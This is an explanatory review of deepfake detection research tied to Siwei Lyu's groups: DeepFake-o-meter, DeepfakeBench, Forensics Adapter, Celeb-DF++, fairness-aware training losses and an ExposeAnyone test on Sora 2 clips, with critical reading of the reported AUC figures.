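The work on voices began in Albany with *Detecting AI-Synthesized Speech Using Bispectral Analysis* (2019), in which AlBadawy, Lyu and Farid measured how strongly sounds at two frequencies are linked to the sound at the sum of those frequencies. These links were unusually strong in synthetic speech. A classifier using eight summary statistics reached an AUC of 0.99 on 1,845 recordings, but only 100 of these were human, and added noise lowered the AUC to 0.88. In Buffalo, Sun, Jia and colleagues looked instead for traces of the vocoder, the network that turns a chart of sound frequencies over time into an audible waveform, in *AI-Synthesized Voice Detection Using Neural Vocoder Artifacts* (2023). They passed 13,201 real recordings through six vocoders, so that each fake differed from its original only in the vocoder's effects, and trained a detector both to spot fakes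 and to name the vocoder. Its equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where it misses the same share of fakes as it wrongly flags among real recordings, was 0.13 percent on their own collection and 26.95 percent on another that included unfamiliar vocoders. Naming the vocoder did not help the detector generalise, since a standard detector trained without that task had a slightly lower error rate on the second collection, 25.98 percent.

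### DeepFake-o-meter

Few journalists can install a research detector, let alone several that need conflicting versions of the same software. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) made 11 detectors available on one website, which they described in *DeepFake-o-meter*. Users uploaded a video or gave a link, chose the detectors and received the results by email, including a graph of the scores from frame to frame. Each detector ran in its own container, which packages a program with the software it needs. Only two of the detectors came from Albany, both versions of the face-warping method. *The MeVer DeepFake Detection Service* (2022), a paper about another group's tool, listed the site, which by then had 12 detectors, among existing services.

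Ju, Sun and colleagues rebuilt the site, partly with money from DARPA's SemaFor programme, and described the new version in *DeepFake-o-meter v2.0* (2024). It had 18 detectors: six for images, seven for video and five for audio. Users must register, and those with ordinary accounts can submit up to 30 files a day. When the server is busy, people who have submitted fewer files go first. A result takes about 30 seconds for an image or audio recording and 90 seconds for a video. The results page gives each detector's estimate of the probability that the file is fake, with links to the detector's paper and code.

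Between 8 February and 1 June 2024, 445 people submitted 4,091 tasks to the DeepFake-o-Meter, and visitors came from 98 countries. By September, the number of submissions since the previous November had passed 6,300, according to the University at Buffalo's *UB’s DeepFake-o-Meter democratizes deepfake detection* (2024). This is a small audience for a website but a large one for detectors that otherwise exist mostly as code for other researchers. Users can also let the laboratory keep their files for research, which gives it examples of fakes that people actually come across.

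Fact-checkers have used the site regularly. The University at Buffalo's *DeepFake-o-meter* page lists a July 2025 article about fact-checking during the India-Pakistan crisis, a check by the Indian outlet Vishvas News that December, and one by the news agency AFP in January 2026. The university's *Siwei Lyu's Lab Tools Help Debunk Fake Netanyahu Video* describes how Boom, another Indian fact-checker, used the site on a fabricated video of the Israeli prime minister's death. The footage also had visible inconsistencies, so that verdict did not depend on the detectors alone. These examples are the best evidence that people outside research use the group's work, though the university is unlikely to advertise cases in which the tool misled someone.

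DeepFake-o-meter's accuracy is hard to judge. When the journalism institute Poynter tried four free tools on a fake Joe Biden robocall, DeepFake-o-meter did best, rating it 69.7 percent likely to be AI-generated. But that test used a single known fake, so it doesn't show how often the tool wrongly flags real recordings.

### What to make of detectors that disagree

The website warns that its detectors are research prototypes and may give inconsistent results. Ju and colleagues explain that a score reflects how closely a file resembles the real or fake examples in that detector's training data. A face-swap detector may therefore give a low score to a video in which a forger changed only the lips. If one detector gives a high score and four give low ones, neither a majority vote nor an average can show whether the first is wrong or is the only one suited to this kind of forgery.

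Running more detectors also produces more false alarms. Suppose that each of five detectors wrongly flags one real video in ten. If their errors were independent, the chance of at least one flagging a given real video would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. In practice, detectors' errors are related because many learned from similar material. Four of the six image detectors in version 2.0 trained wholly or partly on pictures from ProGAN, an early GAN. These four may all miss the same modern fake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent detectors.

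A sensible user would first check which kinds of fake each detector was trained on and ignore detectors that don't fit the case. A high score from a suitable detector is a reason to look for the original footage and find out who posted it first. A low score is weak evidence that a file is real, especially if the generator is new. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a test on deepfakes that circulated on social media in 2024, in which open-source detectors lost roughly half their AUC, enough to bring an almost perfect detector close to guessing. DeepFake-o-meter added five detectors in November 2025, but one of them was the self-blended images method from 2022. Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026) reported Farid's view that deepfakes now evade tools he created.

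### DeepfakeBench

DeepFake-o-meter runs detectors as their developers trained them, so users cannot tell whether one does better because of its method or its training. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) retrained 15 detectors under the same conditions for *DeepfakeBench* and tested them on nine collections. Baoyuan Wu's group at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, led the work. Wu, who had visited Lyu's Albany laboratory a decade earlier, was the corresponding author, and Lyu was the only author from Buffalo.

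Every detector trained on FaceForensics++ and received 32 frames from each video, with faces cropped in the same way to 256 by 256 pixels. The table gives single-frame AUCs for seven of the 15 detectors. The first three are ordinary image classifiers, and the other four have designs specific to forensics.

| Detector | FaceForensics++ (average) | Eight other collections (average) | Celeb-DF |
|---|---|---|---|
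| ResNet | 0.842 | 0.702 | 0.703 |
| Xception | 0.945 | 0.772 | 0.737 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.939 | 0.772 | 0.749 |
| Face warping (Albany) | 0.855 | 0.724 | 0.668 |
| Face X-ray | 0.939 | 0.699 | 0.679 |
| UCF | 0.953 | 0.780 | 0.753 |
| SPSL | 0.941 | 0.788 | 0.765 |

Yan and colleagues mainly found that ordinary classifiers did almost as well as specialised detectors. On unfamiliar collections, the best specialised method beat Xception by only 0.016. The choice of network could matter more. Replacing a single layer of ResNet with a type that Xception uses raised its average over six test sets by 0.042. Starting from a network already trained to recognise everyday objects also helped, by about 10 percent in some tests. Some of the progress that earlier papers credited to new forensic ideas may therefore have come from better networks and training.

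A detector's score can depend heavily on how a study is set up. Xception, trained on the same collection both times, scored 0.653 on Celeb-DF in the Albany group's 2019 tests and 0.737 in Yan and colleagues' tests. Part of the increase may come from the scoring, since Yan and colleagues averaged each detector's three best results.

The benchmark's identical conditions were not equally fair to every method. The program randomly blurred and compressed the images used to train all the detectors, which could hide the faint joins that *Face X-ray* is meant to find. The benchmark also scored frames individually, so it excluded detectors that follow movement through a video. Yan and colleagues left out the head-pose detector because it did not scale well to large collections.

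Albany contributed mostly data. Three of the nine collections, UADFV and two versions of Celeb-DF, came from there. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* credits DeepfakeBench with giving the field common procedures for preparing and testing face forgeries. For its own tests, however, the paper favours fakes found online over older academic collections, on which detectors already score close to the maximum.

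## 2023 to 2026: the former students' own research groups

Yan and colleagues had found that a detector's underlying network could matter more than the forensic idea added to it. At Ocean University of China, Yuezun Li's group tried to benefit from both by fitting a forensic idea to a large general-purpose model. Shu Hu's work since leaving Buffalo includes research on detectors that make more mistakes on some people than on others.

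### Forensics Adapter

Cui, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Forensics Adapter*, started with CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP has learned a wide range of image features, but whatever it has learned about forgery is mixed with everything else. Earlier detectors mostly used CLIP to turn a face into a list of numbers, then trained a classifier on them. Cui and colleagues also leave CLIP's weights unchanged, but they add a much smaller network, the adapter, which runs beside CLIP and has 5.7 million trainable parameters.

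In one training task, taken from *Face X-ray*, the adapter maps the boundary where a forger blended a new face into the original image. The boundary covers so little of the image that a blank map would be almost entirely correct, so Cui and colleagues count errors only in the small square patches that the boundary crosses. The adapter also learns to compare patches within one face, by making its numerical descriptions of forged patches differ from those of genuine ones. A patch counts as forged if the forgery covers more than a tenth of it.

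The adapter's first three layers take in CLIP's image features, and the adapter's output changes how much weight CLIP gives each patch when it summarises the face. Suppose CLIP scores two patches equally, so each gets half the weight. If the adapter adds 2 to the score of the patch with a suspicious edge, that patch's share rises to e²/(e² + 1), or 88 percent. The detector uses these reweighted summaries to classify the face.

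Cui and colleagues trained the detector on FaceForensics++ and tested it on other datasets. The table gives AUCs for whole videos. An extended version, Forensics Adapter++, also uses text during training, such as a caption listing which parts of the face are fake.

| Detector | Celeb-DF | Facebook challenge | Facebook challenge preview | Google's DeepFakeDetection | WildDeepfake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
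| CLIP with a simple classifier | 0.777 | 0.742 | – | 0.834 | – |
| Self-blended images | 0.932 | 0.724 | 0.862 | – | – |
| Forensics Adapter | 0.957 | 0.872 | 0.929 | 0.972 | 0.805 |
| Forensics Adapter++ | 0.940 | 0.887 | 0.947 | 0.965 | 0.867 |

The gain over plain CLIP is large, but the gain over the best rival depends on the collection. On Celeb-DF it was only 0.003, which means little because most rival scores come from other papers with their own set-ups. On Facebook's full challenge collection it was 0.054. Comparing patches seems to have helped more than drawing the line. Removing the patch comparison lowered the single-frame AUC on Celeb-DF from 0.900 to 0.822, while removing the line lowered it to 0.860.

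Lyu co-wrote the extended paper but not the version that Li's group presented in 2025 at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference. The basic method is therefore the Qingdao group's own work.

### Celeb-DF++

*Celeb-DF++*, by Li, Lyu and two of Li's students, has 53,196 fake videos made with 22 methods, while the original Celeb-DF used one. Eight of the methods swap faces. Seven use one person's movements to control a synthetic video of someone else (face reenactment), and seven use a voice recording to control the lips and expression of a face taken from a single frame (talking faces).

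Li and colleagues tested 24 detectors, all trained on FaceForensics++. Every detector had a lower video-level AUC than it had on the original Celeb-DF. The table shows six of them.

| Detector | Celeb-DF | Celeb-DF++ |
|---|---|---|
| Xception | 0.816 | 0.791 |
| CLIP (different set-up from the table above) | 0.882 | 0.792 |
| Self-blended images | 0.794 | 0.734 |
| ProDet | 0.926 | 0.736 |
| Forensics Adapter | 0.957 | 0.751 |
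| Effort | 0.938 | 0.851 |
| Average of all 24 | 0.809 | 0.738 |

Forensics Adapter ranked first on the old collection but tenth on the new one, behind Xception, which was already standard in 2019, and behind CLIP without the adapter. This is probably because the adapter looks for the edge of a pasted face, which a fully generated frame may not have. Li's group published this result about its own detector, much as the Albany group had done with the original Celeb-DF.

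Effort, the best of the 24, also comes from people connected with Lyu, including Yan and Baoyuan Wu, who made DeepfakeBench. It too does poorly on some fakes. When Li and colleagues retrained it on the original Celeb-DF fakes, it scored above 0.92 on each of the seven newer face-swap programs, but only 0.546 on EchoMimic and 0.488 on SadTalker, which are talking-face programs. Its average for single frames fell from 0.830 to 0.790 under moderate compression and to 0.701 under heavy compression.

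The new collection reuses the original's real videos, so its celebrities are still mostly white.

### Pseudo-fakes with sound

Li's group has also returned to pseudo-fakes, which Li and Lyu had used in Albany to train a detector without any deepfakes. Wei (2026), in *Generalizing Video DeepFake Detection by Self-generated Audio-Visual Pseudo-Fakes*, written with Li, makes them from real videos with sound. The program alters a clip in one of these ways:

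- **Shifting the face.** For between half a second and one and a half seconds, it blends in the face from two frames earlier or later. The sound and background stay as they were, so the lips are slightly out of step with the voice.
- **Shifting the sound.** It moves a stretch of the audio by 0.02 to 0.05 seconds and leaves the picture alone.
- **Splicing.** It replaces one frame and its sound with the most similar frame from half a second to a second away. The lips still match the voice, but there is a tiny jump in both.

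The changes have to be small. If the program pasted in random snippets, the detector could learn to spot obvious jumps that a good deepfake would never contain.

Wei trained the detector on 50,000 real clips and pseudo-fakes made from real footage. Its average AUC on three collections of actual deepfakes was 0.949, compared with 0.882 for AVH-Align, an earlier method that also learns from real videos. Without the shifted faces, the average fell to 0.812. Shifting the faces by one or three frames instead of two gave about 0.927. Wei compared these settings on the same three collections, so the 0.949 is probably a little high.

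TalkingHeadBench was a harder test and includes fakes from diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it step by step. Wei's detector scored 0.778 and AVH-Align scored 0.285. A score that far below 0.5 means AVH-Align usually rated the fake as more genuine than the real video, presumably because the generators matched lips to sound so closely.

Wei's paper cites Li and Lyu's face-warping paper among earlier work on pseudo-fakes, but Li co-wrote both papers, so this is not an example of outside researchers adopting the work.

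### Training on the worst errors

In *Improving Fairness in Deepfake Detection* (2023), Yan Ju, Hu and colleagues tried to make detectors fairer by changing the loss, the measure of error that is minimized during training. They cited an earlier study in which detectors' error rates differed by up to 10.7 percentage points between races. Ju and Hu contributed equally to the paper, and Hu and Lyu were its corresponding authors.

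The idea behind their solution comes from Albany and originally had nothing to do with faces. Fan, Lyu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Average Top-k Loss*, noted that training usually minimises the average loss over all examples. A small group of unusual examples hardly affects that average, so the model can neglect them. Minimising the single largest loss has the opposite fault, because one mislabelled example can dominate everything. Fan and colleagues proposed a compromise, the average of the k largest losses:

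L = (ℓ₍₁₎ + ℓ₍₂₎ + … + ℓ₍ₖ₎) / k

Here ℓ₍₁₎ is the largest loss, ℓ₍₂₎ the next largest, and so on. Take ten examples with these losses:

0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.5, 1.4, 2.0

The ordinary average is 0.5 and the maximum is 2.0. With k = 3, the loss is (2.0 + 1.4 + 0.5)/3, or 1.3. The seven easy examples no longer count, so the model can lower the loss only by doing better on the three hard ones.

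Sorting the losses at every step would be inconvenient, so Fan and colleagues use an equivalent formula. It finds the cutoff λ that makes the following as small as possible:

λ + (1/k) × the sum of max(0, ℓᵢ − λ) over all examples

In the example, λ = 0.3 gives 0.3 + (1.7 + 1.1 + 0.2)/3, which is again 1.3. Only losses above the cutoff contribute. Training can therefore alternate between adjusting the cutoff and adjusting the model.

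Shu Hu took up the subject as Lyu's student, but was not involved in the 2017 paper, whose fourth author is Bao-Gang Hu. Shu Hu's dissertation, *Rank-Based Losses in Machine Learning and Deep Learning*, and a 2022 survey written with Xin Wang and Lyu, *Rank-based Decomposable Losses in Machine Learning*, are both about losses of this type. *Robust AI-Generated Face Detection with Imbalanced Data* (2025) cites the dissertation and the fairness paper.

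Ju and colleagues offer one method for training data that does not record race or gender. The user chooses the smallest share of the data that a group might make up, say 30 percent, and training minimises the average of the worst 30 percent of losses. This average is called conditional value at risk, and for a fixed set of examples it equals the average top-k loss. Minimising it protects groups that nobody has identified. In the example, the three worst losses average 1.3, so no group of three or more people can have a higher average loss. Reducing that figure lowers the limit for every such group.

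Their other method needs demographic labels. It calculates each group's loss by averaging the largest losses within that group, which keeps the more common class, real or fake, from outweighing the other. It then averages the largest group losses, so the groups with the highest losses influence training the most.

The table shows how this second method affected Xception. The fairness gap is the difference between the highest and lowest false alarm rates among eight groups, formed by combining two genders with four racial categories. All percentages use a threshold of 0.5.

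| Collection | Training | Fairness gap (points) | False alarms | Fakes caught | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | Ordinary | 17.9 | 22.1% | 94.4% | 0.928 |
| FaceForensics++ | Fair | 6.6 | 11.5% | 95.4% | 0.975 |
| Celeb-DF | Ordinary | 11.8 | 13.0% | 95.8% | 0.972 |
| Celeb-DF | Fair | 3.8 | 2.1% | 84.5% | 0.980 |
| Google's DeepFakeDetection | Ordinary | 8.7 | 25.0% | 96.0% | 0.929 |
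| Google's DeepFakeDetection | Fair | 7.2 | 27.8% | 96.0% | 0.932 |
| Facebook challenge | Ordinary | 20.2 | 7.3% | 76.3% | 0.924 |
| Facebook challenge | Fair | 11.2 | 4.3% | 75.1% | 0.949 |

The gap narrowed on all four collections, and the AUC did not fall. On Celeb-DF, however, fair training cut false alarms to 2.1 percent while raising the share of missed fakes from about 4 to 15 percent. A detector that gives lower scores to everything would show the same pattern. With so few false alarms, the groups cannot differ much, so part of the smaller gap could have come from raising the original detector's threshold. The paper does not compare the detectors at matched false alarm rates, which would show how large that part is.

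The result on FaceForensics++ is stronger because the detector caught slightly more fakes with half the false alarms. But the improvement varied between training runs. Over five runs, the average gap fell from 24.0 to 11.5 points, a smaller proportional drop than in the single run in the table.

As an alternative, Ju and colleagues tried discarding training examples until every group was the same size. This widened the gap on FaceForensics++ to 28.9 points and lowered the AUC to 0.832, because the detector had too little data to learn from.

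In all these experiments, the training and test videos came from the same collection. In *Preserving Fairness Generalization in Deepfake Detection* (2024), Lin, He and colleagues, including Ju and Hu, addressed the harder problem of keeping a detector fair on fakes from other collections. *FairReL* (2026), a newer fairness method, cites this paper, DeepfakeBench and the Albany head-pose paper.

### A test on Sora 2

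The most serious challenge to the Qingdao detector comes from Kaede Shiohara and Toshihiko Yamasaki of the University of Tokyo, who were among the people who had done most to develop pseudo-fakes. They created the self-blended images method in 2022. In *ExposeAnyone* (2026), they and Vladislav Golyanik of the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Germany argued that detectors trained on fakes or pseudo-fakes inevitably become tuned to the forgeries they have seen.

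Their detector learns only from real videos and checks whether a particular person moves like themselves. It works as follows:

1. Software reduces the face in each frame to 53 numbers, 50 for expression and three for the jaw.
2. A diffusion model learns from 445 hours of video to recover these numbers from a noisy version, with the soundtrack as a guide. This teaches it how faces in general move during speech.
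3. For each person to be protected, a small add-on learns that person's habits from about a minute of genuine footage.
4. Given a suspect video, the program measures the model's error with the add-on and divides it by the error without it.

If the error is 0.40 with the add-on and 0.50 without it, the ratio is 0.8, so knowing the person's habits improved the prediction and the video is probably real. If the errors are 0.52 and 0.50, the ratio is 1.04 and the video looks suspicious. Dividing the errors matters because some speech is harder to predict, whoever is talking. The error with the add-on did not separate real videos from fake ones by itself.

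Shiohara and colleagues tested the method on Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, which can put a consenting person into a new scene. They used 36 real and 36 fake clips of the YouTuber iJustine, the investor Mark Cuban and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The table compares average AUCs on these clips with averages on four older collections.

| Detector | Four older collections | Sora 2 |
|---|---|---|
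| *Face X-ray* | 0.614 | 0.229 |
| Self-blended images | 0.855 | 0.472 |
| Forensics Adapter | 0.903 | 0.613 |
| Effort | 0.897 | 0.678 |
| ID-Reveal | 0.702 | 0.810 |
| ExposeAnyone | 0.952 | 0.944 |

The paper's 0.944 is an AUC, not the share of fakes caught, which would depend on the threshold. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics, in *Researchers develop new method for detecting manipulated videos*, nonetheless reported that the method identified almost 95 percent of the manipulated videos. It also reported that earlier detectors barely beat a coin toss, but in the paper ID-Reveal, from 2021, did much better than that. Like the new method, ID-Reveal compares a suspect video with genuine footage of the person, which suggests that such footage accounted for much of the advantage.

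The test is also small, with 12 real and 12 fake clips per person. ExposeAnyone scored 1.00 for Altman but 0.847 for Cuban. Forensics Adapter ranged from 0.389 for iJustine to 0.826 for Cuban, so its average is a poor guide to how it would do on other people. Cui and colleagues designed Forensics Adapter for altered faces and explicitly excluded images generated from scratch. Sora 2 is therefore a fair test of whether the detector is enough for current fakes, but not of their claims.

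Shiohara and colleagues compared their method with the Qingdao group's detector as one of the strongest existing methods, which is good evidence that researchers elsewhere take the detector seriously. They left out the group's Celeb-DF and Celeb-DF++ datasets because, by their account, these lack the audio that their method needs. They credit the idea of using reference footage to protect a particular person to Agarwal, Farid and colleagues' 2019 paper on world leaders, so that part of the method comes from Farid's work rather than Lyu's.

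ExposeAnyone needs genuine footage of a person to learn from, so it cannot check videos of strangers or of people who do not exist. It also takes about 46 seconds to check an eight-second clip on a powerful graphics card, compared with 0.37 seconds for Forensics Adapter. A news agency could use it to check a suspicious speech by a president, but a platform could not run it on every upload.
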